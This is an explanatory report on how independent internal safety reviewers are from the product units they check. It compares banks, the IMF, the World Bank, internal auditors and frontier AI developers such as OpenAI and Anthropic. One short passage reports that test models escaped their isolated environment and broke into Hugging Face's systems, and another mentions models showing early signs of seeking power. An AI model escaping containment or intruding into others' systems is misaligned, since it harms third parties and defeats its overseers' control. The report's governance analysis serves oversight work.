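# Independence of internal safety review from the product units it reviews

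## Reviewers who depend on the people they review

In an internal safety review, an organisation's employees check another unit's work for risks, before or after it reaches the outside world. Banks review their own loans, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, reviews its own policies and programmes, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models review those models. Insiders know the work and can see material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders, but they also need a lot from the colleagues whose work they judge.

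Here, "product unit" means the part of an organisation that builds, sells or lends, and whose work is under review. In an AI company, it includes the research teams that train models for release. Suppose a safety team of twelve at an AI company must report on a new model due for release in three weeks. The product unit has spent most of a year on the model. Its engineers run the systems the safety team uses for its tests, and they hold the logs of how the model behaved during training. The heads of the two teams report to the same executive, who has already promised customers a release date.

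The twelve depend on the product unit, or on that executive, for information, money, career advancement and permission to publish. An engineer who is busy with the launch can hold up a test by answering slowly. The executive divides one budget between the team that ships the model and the team that may delay it. The executive also decides on promotions, and some of the twelve may hope to move to the product unit one day. Someone other than the twelve decides whether an unfavourable report reaches the company's board or the public. These dependencies can make the report milder than the evidence warrants even if everyone involved is honest. Later sections discuss each dependency and the remedies that different institutions have tried.

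### Boards, auditors and evaluators

A reporting line is the chain of people a reviewer answers to, who set the reviewer's pay, tasks and promotion. The usual proposal for making reviewers more independent is to have them report to the board instead of to a manager. *Glossary Comparison* (2024), from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body that sets standards for internal auditors, defines a board as the "highest-level body charged with governance". That covers a company's board of directors, its audit committee or a group of elected officials. In an organisation with no such body, "board" means whoever acts as the highest authority, which can be senior management. A reviewer there could formally report to the board and still answer to the people who run the business.

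Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Loosely, it is any audit that an organisation's own people carry out. In corporate governance, it is a particular unit that checks whether the organisation's risk management and controls work, and that reports to the board as well as to management. Here, the term has the narrower meaning. An external audit is done by people from outside the organisation, as when an accounting firm checks a company's financial statements.

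A lender may have an independent evaluation office, an internal unit that assesses its operations and reports to the board instead of management. The IMF has had one since 2001. Banks also do a more routine check called loan review, or credit risk review, in which staff who had no part in approving a loan assess how sound it is and whether the loan officer rated it correctly.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) applies the term to any developer that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the risks the developer tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a stated danger level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of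 the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice take on a similar duty for models that pose systemic risk and must have the framework ready before release.

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires such a report to cover the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, the test results relevant to each, the safeguards in place, and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

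### The three lines model

Many large organisations sort these roles with the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who run the activity (first line), those who set and monitor risk rules (second line) and internal audit (third line). In the standard IIA version, the first two lines belong to management, the third answers to the board, and external auditors are outside all three. The lines describe roles and need not match departments, so one team, or even one person, can hold both first-line and second-line duties. All three lines operate at the same time, rather than passing work from one to the next.

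At a bank, for example, a loan officer lends to a building firm and rates the loan for the risk that the firm will not repay. This is first-line work, and US regulators rely on it heavily. The *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems*, which the Federal Reserve and three other agencies issued in May 2020, explains that loan officers are in frequent contact with borrowers and usually notice trouble before anyone else. It also warns banks not to rely on them too much. A reviewer who has no control over the loan and took no part in approving it therefore checks the rating. If the reviewer rates the loan lower than the officer did, the lower rating typically stands until someone presents information that persuades the reviewer or an arbiter. Internal audit takes no part in this work so that it can audit the reviewers.

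The agencies' guidance does not use the three-lines scheme, and loan review fits it a little awkwardly. The agencies think it prudent for loan reviewers to report directly to the board, which is more of a third-line arrangement. But internal audit must be able to audit loan review, so loan review belongs most naturally in the second line. The rule for disagreements is perhaps more interesting, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever holds the more optimistic view. The invented team of twelve has no such rule. If the team thinks the model is dangerous and the product unit does not, the executive they share decides.

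*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gave the fullest early account of how the three lines model applies to AI companies. Researchers and product developers form the first line, and the lead of each research project or product is responsible for its risks. A risk management team and the legal and compliance staff form the second line, which advises the developers but also monitors and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line, and might commission an outside audit or hire experts to attack an AI model in search of risks that the other two lines missed. At the time, Schuett found no public sign that either the big technology companies or the smaller research labs had adopted the three lines model. The big companies had internal audit units, though these often neglected the wider social risks of AI, and the labs usually had no such units.

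The team of twelve would ordinarily belong to the second line, since it tests and challenges others' work and does not build the product. But Schuett wrote that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably avoid giving them second-line duties. So the people with the best technical understanding of a model's dangers may have no clear place in the scheme.

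The IIA treats only the third line, internal audit, as independent, so it matters which line reviewers are in. Second-line staff may report to the board, and in some regulated financial firms the law requires them to, but the IIA still considers them "never fully independent from management". Their advice feeds into management's decisions, and they share responsibility for the results. Internal audit has stronger protection because the board hires and fires its head, approves and funds its work plan, and can meet the head without managers present. Internal auditors also must not give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. The IIA's guidance is that a qualified third party should provide it instead. Under that rule, a safety team that had helped to design a model's safeguards could not give the board independent assurance that those safeguards work.

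The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said that their organisation followed it. That figure excludes respondents who had not heard of the model, so it probably overstates adoption. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the share was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. There is some research on internal audit by itself. For example, in a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

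Critics have objected that three layers of reviewers create a false sense of security, with each layer assuming that another is handling the problem, and that second-line staff may be too close to the profit-seekers or lack the skill to challenge them. The objection most relevant to the team of twelve is that second-line reviewers may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett takes these objections as reasons to implement the model carefully, which seems fair, but defining roles better doesn't address the last one if the product unit still holds the logs.

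### What the reviewers look at, and when

Lenders, auditors and AI developers all use the word "review" for rather different activities.

| Reviewers | What they review | When | For whom | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF evaluation office | Policies, themes and processes | Mostly after the event | Executive Board, then the public | Questions and methods that the office chooses for each evaluation |
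| Loan review in a bank | Loans and their risk ratings | Typically every year, and on renewal | Management and the board | The bank's rating system and lending policies, and the law |
| Internal audit | Risk management, controls and governance | On a plan that the board approves | The board and management | Criteria for each audit |
| External financial audit | Financial statements | After the accounting period ends | Shareholders, lenders and regulators | A recognised accounting standard |
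| Safety review at an AI developer | Models and their safeguards | Before release, and at intervals afterwards | Executives, the board and, in part, the public | Largely the developer's own safety framework |

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office works slowly, largely by design. Under its *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), it studies broad subjects rather than individual projects. Over the past decade its evaluations have generally taken about 23 months, and it would like to get closer to 18. Its founding terms also require it to avoid interfering with current operations, including active lending programmes. The office acknowledges a tension between this requirement and the usefulness of its work, and it has begun to add early-stage evaluations, which can start while a policy is still being carried out but cannot judge its final results. The delay helps the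 reviewers in one way, because by the time they report there is often no pending deal for their findings to upset.

Commercial banks cannot wait that long, because loan review is meant to catch a weakening loan while the bank can still limit its losses. They therefore review loans yearly and report the results to the board every quarter, or sooner if a bad trend appears. How closely lenders resemble AI developers depends on the lender. Loan review is more like AI safety review because both involve current risks and impatient colleagues.

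Auditors have a different advantage in that they can cite written criteria. The IIA glossary defines a finding as a gap between the criteria and the actual condition of whatever the auditor is examining. An accountant who objects to a company's figures can cite a rule in the accounting standard that the company did not write. The two sides may still argue over how the rule applies, but they don't first have to agree on what sound accounts would look like.

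AI reviewers have much less to cite, and what they review keeps changing. California law requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Their frameworks must describe how they review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The findings therefore arrive when they can do the most good, but also when they hurt the product unit most. Anthropic's risk reports are less frequent, coming every three to six months, with separate analyses in between for models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

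The standards that reviewers apply also change. Anthropic brought five versions of its framework into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Frequent revision is defensible in a field changing this fast, and the company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as one. California's law constrains developers somewhat by requiring large ones to comply with their own frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the developers still write the rules. A reviewer inside such a company may have to decide both what the model can do and how much danger is too much, and the product unit is likely to have its own views on the second question.

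Outside reviewers might eventually provide the missing standard. Anthropic plans to have them comment publicly on its risk reports, and calls this an experiment for which "there are no well-established organizations or procedures".

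## What independence consists of

Lenders, auditors and bank regulators have long had written rules for judging whether a reviewer is independent, but they divide the subject differently and sometimes use the same word for different things.

### Three kinds of independence

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office distinguishes organisational, operational and behavioural independence.

Reviewers have organisational independence if the people they review do not control their place in the structure. At the IMF's evaluation office, the Director hires the staff and decides how the office is organised, and neither the IMF's management nor its Executive Board controls the work. Although the office reports to the Board, it needs independence from it because the Board approves the IMF's loans and policies, so an evaluation of a failed loan is partly an evaluation of the Board.

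Operational independence means that reviewers choose their own topics and methods, control their own budget and can get the evidence they need. The office asks the Board, management, staff and the public for ideas and draws up a list of about ten topics, but the Director makes the final choice alone. The Board approves the office's budget, which the Director prepares separately from management's budget process. IMF staff must hand over most documents the office requests.

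Behavioural independence means that loyalty, fear and personal interest do not sway the reviewers' judgement. It is the hardest kind to verify, because anyone can look up who appoints the Director, but a reviewer who softens a sentence to spare a former colleague may leave no trace and may not even notice doing it. The office uses workshops, outside readers and comments from IMF staff to improve its drafts. These checks are probably better at catching unfair criticism than at catching omissions, because the staff under review have a strong reason to object to unfair criticism and little reason to point out problems the reviewers left out.

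The team of twelve at the imaginary AI company lacks organisational independence because it shares an executive with the product unit. It lacks operational independence because the product unit's engineers run its test systems and hold the logs. Its members could differ in their behavioural independence.

The IMF's evaluators follow the standards of the Evaluation Cooperation Group, whose members are the heads of evaluation at the IMF and the big development banks. But the group doesn't use the same three categories. Its *Good Practice Standards on Independence of International Financial Institutions' Central Evaluation Departments* (2010) have four headings, which date from 2003: organisational independence, behavioural independence, protection from outside interference, and avoidance of conflicts of interest. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Template for Assessing the Independence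 of Evaluation Organizations* (2014) lists what belongs under each.

In that template, "behavioural independence" is mainly the ability and willingness to issue strong, candid reports. It also includes choosing one's own topics and having a protected budget, which the IMF's office counts as operational independence. The office uses "behavioural independence" for something closer to what the template calls conflicts of interest, such as family ties, a financial stake, or applying for a job with the unit under review. So a claim that a team has behavioural independence could mean that it writes candid reports or that its members have no conflicts of interest. This report uses the IMF office's meaning.

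The group also cautions that independence is a means of making evaluations impartial and believable, not an end in itself, and that it "does not mean isolation". Evaluators may consult the people they evaluate, and staff below the head of the evaluation unit may move between evaluation and lending, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

### Auditors and bank regulators

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since 2025, define independence as the audit unit's freedom from conditions that may keep it from working without bias, and objectivity as the individual auditor's "unbiased mental attitude". An auditor can therefore be objective even if the unit isn't independent, and vice versa.

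The standards are most useful for their examples of how independence fails. In one, the head of audit reports administratively to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which the same officer runs. The team of twelve is in much the same position. In others, managers withhold records, press auditors to change a finding, or cut the audit budget until the unit can't do its job. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the unit is independent and report any incidents that may have compromised its independence.

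Under these rules, the head of audit, the board and senior management can agree that a particular safeguard is unnecessary, provided that the head of audit records the reasons and what will replace it. An audit unit can therefore conform to the standards without one of the protections they normally require.

The Federal Reserve and the other US banking agencies use a narrower test that applies to the individual loan. Reviewers must take no part in approving the loan and must not be influenced by the people who approved it. At a small bank where fuller separation is impractical, one loan officer may review another's loans if the reviewer had no part in making or approving them and the rating does not affect the reviewer's pay.

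| | IMF Independent Evaluation Office | Evaluation Cooperation Group | Institute of Internal Auditors | Federal Reserve and other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Executive Board | Governing board | Board, often with an administrative link to a manager | Board or a board committee, as a matter of prudence |
| Choice of topics | Director, after consultation | The evaluation unit; the board may endorse | Head of audit proposes, board approves | Board typically approves the scope |
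| Budget | Board approves | Board approves; management has no say over approval | Board approves | No rule |
| Access | Broad, with a few exceptions | Unrestricted inside the institution | Unrestricted | No explicit right, but reviewers must keep their own view |
| Reviewing one's own past work | No specific rule | Forbidden | Objectivity presumed impaired for 12 months | Forbidden for loans the reviewer approved |
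| Publication | Expected | Under a policy that the board approves | After legal or management advice, where required | No rule |

The four are most alike on the reporting line. The largest gaps are in the banking guidance, which has no rules on who appoints or dismisses the head of loan review. It also doesn't cover publication, perhaps because government examiners check banks' loan ratings anyway. Internal auditors write mainly for the board and management, so their standards offer little guidance on publishing findings. The IMF office's policy sets no waiting period before staff can evaluate a subject they once worked on, although most of the office's full-time staff come from outside the IMF.

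The agreement is also weaker evidence than four independent lists would provide, because the lists borrow from one another. The World Bank template cites the internal auditors' and accountants' codes among its sources, and the IMF's office follows the Evaluation Cooperation Group. The lists still carry some weight as the considered views of people who do the work.

### How the World Bank's evaluators came to report to the board

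The World Bank developed its version in stages. In September 1970 its president, Robert McNamara, set up a small evaluation unit in the Programming and Budgeting Department. In a circular now in the World Bank Group Archives' *Operations Evaluation* file, he asked the unit to find out whether completed projects had produced the benefits the Bank expected when it approved them. Until then, lending staff had mostly looked back at old projects while preparing new loans, and seldom had time to examine them in depth.

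The unit was placed in the budget department, which did not run the loans, so it already had some distance from the people who did. *Institutionalizing the Evaluation Function at the World Bank* (Weiner, 2002) describes this placement as a way to ensure independence. But the department was also central to McNamara's drive to lend more, and *The First Experiments in Operations Evaluation* (Willoughby, 2002) says the new unit was meant to be a confidential tool for management. Willoughby, who ran the unit, recalls that McNamara insisted it reach its own conclusions, which was a valuable protection but depended on McNamara.

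By early 1972 the US Congress and its audit arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO), were pressing for something firmer. They wanted the Bank to produce evaluations or let them carry out their own. According to GAO's *Effectiveness of the World Bank's Independent Review and Evaluation System*, US law required the American president to seek an independent review system at the Bank. McNamara released the unit's first two big studies to the Bank's board, and talks with the US government turned to where the evaluators should be placed.

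In July 1973 the World Bank moved its evaluators into a new Operations Evaluation Department, under a vice president who had no responsibility for lending and also supervised internal audit. The move was meant to reduce the risk that management would have, or appear to have, a conflict of interest. That November, a committee of six board members began to oversee the department (World Bank, 2002). The department's head still answered to a vice president, so the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, as the evaluation unit is now called, overstates the 1973 department's independence when it describes it as "wholly independent".

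The board removed that link in October 1974, when it decided that the department would report directly to the board and keep only an administrative tie to the president. A new director-general would lead the evaluators. Only the board could remove the director-general, who normally could not take another job at the Bank afterwards. The department's independence therefore no longer depended on a sympathetic vice president, which mattered because the one then in office was about to retire.

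The new arrangement had an awkward start. The president, who also chaired the board, could propose up to three candidates to it. McNamara proposed only one, Mervyn Weiner, then the vice president for lending in South Asia, who took office in October 1975. Under the internal auditors' current standards, Weiner would be presumed to lack objectivity about South Asian lending for a year after leaving that job. He maintains that independence was never a problem in practice, and recalls a board member telling him that serious early doubts had proved misplaced. His testimony is interesting, but he has more reason than anyone to remember events this way.

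Weiner worried that the evaluators were too detached. Most had little experience of the Bank's operations, and when they rejected a comment from lending staff, they left it out of the final report. The staff resented this, which made them less willing to learn from the reports. From 1976 lending staff had to write their own account of every completed project, and evaluators had to include the staff's objections in reports to the board. The board could then see both sides of a dispute, and lending staff could no longer criticise an evaluation without first committing to a view of their own.

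In Weiner's time the board's audit committee rejected proposals to publish even particularly interesting reports, and regular disclosure began only after the Bank adopted a new policy in 1993. The Independent Review Panel's *External Review of the Independent Evaluation Group of the World Bank Group* (2022) found that the board committee now overseeing the evaluators has trouble holding either them or management to their commitments, partly because its chair serves for only two years and its membership keeps changing.

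### Expertise, honesty, power and being external

Weiner's early colleagues were fairly independent, but the lending staff didn't consider them very expert. Independence and expertise often conflict, since the people who know most about a loan or an AI model have usually worked on it. A team that can't recognise a dangerous result is of little use, even if no one can pressure it. Internal auditors and bank regulators both treat competence as a requirement separate from independence.

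Honesty is also separate from independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors expects auditors to tell the truth even when doing so may harm them personally, and organisational independence is meant to reduce that risk. Weiner describes a report that criticised one of the Bank's farm-advice programmes. The author's former colleagues in the central agricultural staff refused to comment on the draft and asked Weiner to drop the report. Weiner offered to withdraw it if they gave a good reason, but said it would otherwise go to the board with a note recording their refusal. A senior vice president settled the matter, and the author soon got the job they wanted elsewhere in the Bank. The author was honest, but the threat worked because Weiner could go to the board directly.

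Independent reviewers often have no power to stop anything. If managers accept more risk than the organisation says it will tolerate, the head of internal audit must raise the matter with senior executives and then, if necessary, the board, but isn't responsible for resolving it. At the IMF, the Board chooses which of the evaluators' recommendations to endorse, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office notes that a Board member who says nothing about a recommendation counts as supporting management's position on it. Loan reviewers have more influence, since their lower rating normally stands, but they don't decide whether to lend.

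A veto can reduce a safety team's independence. A team that approves each release shares responsibility for the decision and has a reason to defend it later. An organisation may still want to give the team a veto, but someone else should then review its approvals.

People perhaps most often confuse independence with being external. The head of the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group has argued that outsiders may be more impartial, but not necessarily, and that they take much longer to understand an institution, find information and win trust. As an internal evaluator, the head has an interest in making this argument. But it seems right that outsiders aren't necessarily more impartial, because an outside firm that hopes for another contract can depend on a company as much as an employee does.

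### Three hard cases

A safety team that reports to the board, and whose head only the board can dismiss, has organisational independence, but it lacks operational independence if all its data come from the product unit. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies address almost the same problem in a footnote. Loan reviewers may use information from other units, but they must assess it critically, form their own view, and not rely on it exclusively.

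It is acceptable for the product unit to supply data if the reviewers can check them. The World Bank's evaluators relied heavily on reports by lending staff, but a February 1976 progress paper in the World Bank Group Archives shows that they also made field visits for about 85% of that year's project audits. A safety team could likewise rerun some of the tests or draw its own sample from the logs. If it can do neither, its report is largely the product unit's account of itself, and because the team reports directly to the board, directors may trust the report more than they should.

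A team that sits inside the product unit but may publish without approval has nearly the opposite problem. The Evaluation Cooperation Group regards disclosure as an important part of behavioural independence, so the team would get some credit for that. It would still fail every organisational test, because the head of the product unit sets its tasks and pay. The head can't suppress a finished report but can move the team to other work before it starts one, and outsiders have no way of knowing which reports were never written.

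The small-bank exception does not apply to this team, because it is meant for banks with few people or resources, and a frontier AI developer can hardly claim to be short of staff. Such a team might still do more for the public than one with a stronger structure. The World Bank's evaluators had a much stronger structure in Weiner's years, but the public could not read their reports.

When a company chooses its own outside evaluator, the evaluator's independence depends on who in the company makes the choice. The Evaluation Cooperation Group lets management take part in the search for a head of evaluation if the board makes the final decision. US banking agencies allow a bank's board to hire an outside firm for loan review, though the board remains responsible for the system. They see further independence issues if the firm is also the bank's external auditor. By these standards, an outside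 evaluator chosen by the product unit is not independent. One chosen by the board is more independent, except when the board's own conduct is in question.

Reviewers with ties to the body that commissioned them may still criticize it. The World Bank board's evaluation committee commissioned and oversaw the 2022 review of the Bank's evaluators. One of the three members of the Independent Review Panel had sat on the Bank's board, and another had been on its senior staff. The panel still began its recommendations by telling the committee to get better at steering the evaluation system, though the criticism was gentle and put much of the blame on a broad mandate and urgent distractions.

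### A checklist for any review team

These questions apply to an audit unit, a loan review department or an AI safety team. Answers should come from both the organisation's written rules and its past conduct, since the two can differ.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the head of the team, and is that person also responsible for the work under review?
2. Who decides the reviewers' pay and promotion, and do the people under review have a say?
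3. Who chooses the topics, and can a manager remove one?
4. Who approves the team's budget, and could the product unit's managers cut it?
5. Can reviewers examine original records, question staff and run their own tests, or do they see only what the product unit sends them?
6. Did any of the reviewers recently work on the thing they are reviewing, or are any of them seeking a job with the unit that made it?
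7. Can anyone outside the team change or hold back a finding before the board sees it?
8. When reviewers and the product unit disagree, does the board see both views?
9. Who decides whether the public can read the report?
10. Has the team ever delivered a seriously unfavourable report, and what happened to the people who wrote it?

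## Whom safety reviewers answer to in AI companies

Safety reviewers at an AI company may have the right to advise on a release or to block it. If they can only advise, they can warn the person in charge that a model is too dangerous, but that person may release it anyway. If they can block the release, it cannot go ahead until they agree. The internal rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published show who has which right. At both companies, the people closest to the tests mostly just advise.

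### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some that it uses only internally. Before a release, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from different parts of the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs closer study. If it has crossed one, the group also reads a report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

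OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without consulting the group, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, so leadership can let the term of someone who gives unwelcome advice run out instead of dismissing them. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said the rotation was meant to balance experience with fresh perspectives. That aim is reasonable, but a longer term that only the board could cut short would also serve it.

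Some of the rules protect the group's advice. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. An executive who overruled the group would therefore have to expect colleagues to find out. However, OpenAI also expects the group to try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible, but it gives the advisers the job of considering the drawbacks of delay, which the product unit will surely raise anyway.

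In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under a vice president for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. OpenAI disputes a newspaper report, covered in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), that it disbanded its Preparedness team that month.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, has the right to block a release. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until the company resolves any safety concerns. This power gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for undertakings from OpenAI. According to a summary by Not For Private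 Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and can require the company to take precautions, up to halting a release. The summary also says that the company's directors must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, not the shareholders' financial interests.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its frequent requests for more information before final review had also delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is useful evidence that the committee does more than receive reports, though it comes from the committee's own chair and lacks details of when or why the delays happened. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee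 or that the delays were short enough to tolerate.

The committee may lack the means to intervene often. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any dedicated staff to help oversee the company. When the group published its update in September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other directors were largely overseeing themselves. The undertakings require at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. The nonprofit, now called OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, so his appointment probably meets the requirement.

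The extent of the committee's power is also unclear, because OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Containment had failed before, and the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about those earlier failures. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its power to halt the work in response to them.

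Parts of the *Preparedness Framework* are out of date. It predates the restructuring, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU rules, still refers readers to the older document for details of how the company decides on releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage from research to public release. The results may go to the advisory group, and the board's committee oversees the process. So the division of powers seems much the same, although the word "may" suggests that the group does not see everything.

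### Anthropic's scaling officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, carries out the company's scaling policy and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. For the periodic risk reports, Anthropic's own experts write a draft, ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models.

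Since the chief executive and the officer decide together, the officer can presumably block a release by refusing to agree. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them, and it does not specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them. If the chief executive holds all three powers, the officer may find it hard to refuse.

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of breaches. They may therefore end up judging their own decisions. Anthropic has some safeguards against this. Staff can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and if the report concerns the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on such reports and must approve any change to the policy. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its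 main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some directors, normally receive a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Both also receive the internal comments, which is a good rule because directors can see which objections the final version failed to answer. The World Bank's board gained similar information when evaluators had to pass on the lending staff's objections. The weakness is that the report arrives after approval, so a director who disagrees has to get a decision reversed, which is harder than declining to approve it.

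According to Anthropic's list of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report since April 2026, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Neither power lets the Trust stop a release, but it no longer has to rely entirely on the company's own account.

The board and the Trust must approve a risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer, when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar risks. The extra approval seems wise, since a company in a race can nearly always point to a less careful competitor. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI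 would have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but its leadership makes the decision unless the board steps in.

Anthropic's reviewers once had a firmer rule to rely on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with narrower ones. For example, it still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

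The change makes the reviewers' position harder because they now generally have to persuade two executives that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, whereas under the old rule they could point to a missing safeguard. But the old rule may have been weaker than it looked. Schuett points out that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

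### Advice, approval and appeal

| Company | Adviser | Decider | Appeal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | A board committee can delay or halt a release | Test results and reasons for release, sometimes redacted |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and colleagues who comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust hear afterwards, but must approve first if rivals' risks are central to the case | Risk report, with redactions disclosed |

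The fourth column's heading, "Appeal", overstates what reviewers can do. Directors can step in at either company, but neither set of rules gives reviewers a right to take a lost argument to the board. Staff can report a breach of the rules, but a reviewer who thinks the chief executive followed every step and still reached the wrong answer has no breach to report. Bank loan reviewers are better off here because when they give a loan a lower rating, that rating normally stands.

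OpenAI's board committee has the clearer right to block, while at Anthropic a safety official takes part in the decision. A company could have both arrangements. The official's role is probably more useful in routine cases, because the official sees every risk report before the company acts on it. In a serious clash, though, a chief executive would find it harder to overrule a committee of directors than an employee.

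It is less clear whom safety reviewers answer to at Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2024, Schuett described Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. Schuett relied on a 2023 document and did not say who can overrule the council, so the description is a poor guide to how Google releases models now. The chief executives of Google and Meta have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, but it does not establish who makes release decisions.

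### The case for internal audit

OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's scaling officer both belong to management. Schuett argues for an internal audit unit, and a central reason is that it would give the board a source of information outside management. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that estimate. Schuett cites OpenAI's board as a cautionary example. It dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld important information. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

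Auditors could also look for faults in the safety tests. If a company never tests for some dangerous ability, auditors could question how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to real use, so auditors could predict later results from earlier ones and see how often they are right. A model's developers often run the tests during its training, and may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Auditors could sit in when the developers discuss results and challenge their conclusions. They could also interview staff and read documents to learn whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the formal steps.

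Internal auditors would give the imaginary team of twelve an ally that its executive does not control. If the product unit withheld the training logs, the team could tell the auditors, who could tell the board. Schuett similarly suggests that internal audit act as a contact point for whistleblowers. For instance, an engineer could go to the auditors if they believed a model showed early signs of seeking power but the research lead threatened to fire anyone who spoke up. Internal auditors don't typically do this, but it would at least keep confidential information within the company.

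Schuett also concedes that internal audit has several limits, including that it can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustments before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might even be in a developer's interest, and mentions that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example shows that a hasty launch can be expensive, but it is weak support for internal audit, because an audit of safeguards against catastrophic risks would hardly have caught a chatbot's mistakes in a demonstration.

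A more serious problem is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The board might then trust the executives more because the auditors repeat what they say. Schuett suggests using outside auditors as well. Qualified staff are also hard to find because few candidates know both AI and internal audit, so Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Schuett still favors internal audit despite these problems, which seems right as long as directors don't treat the unit's existence as proof that it works.

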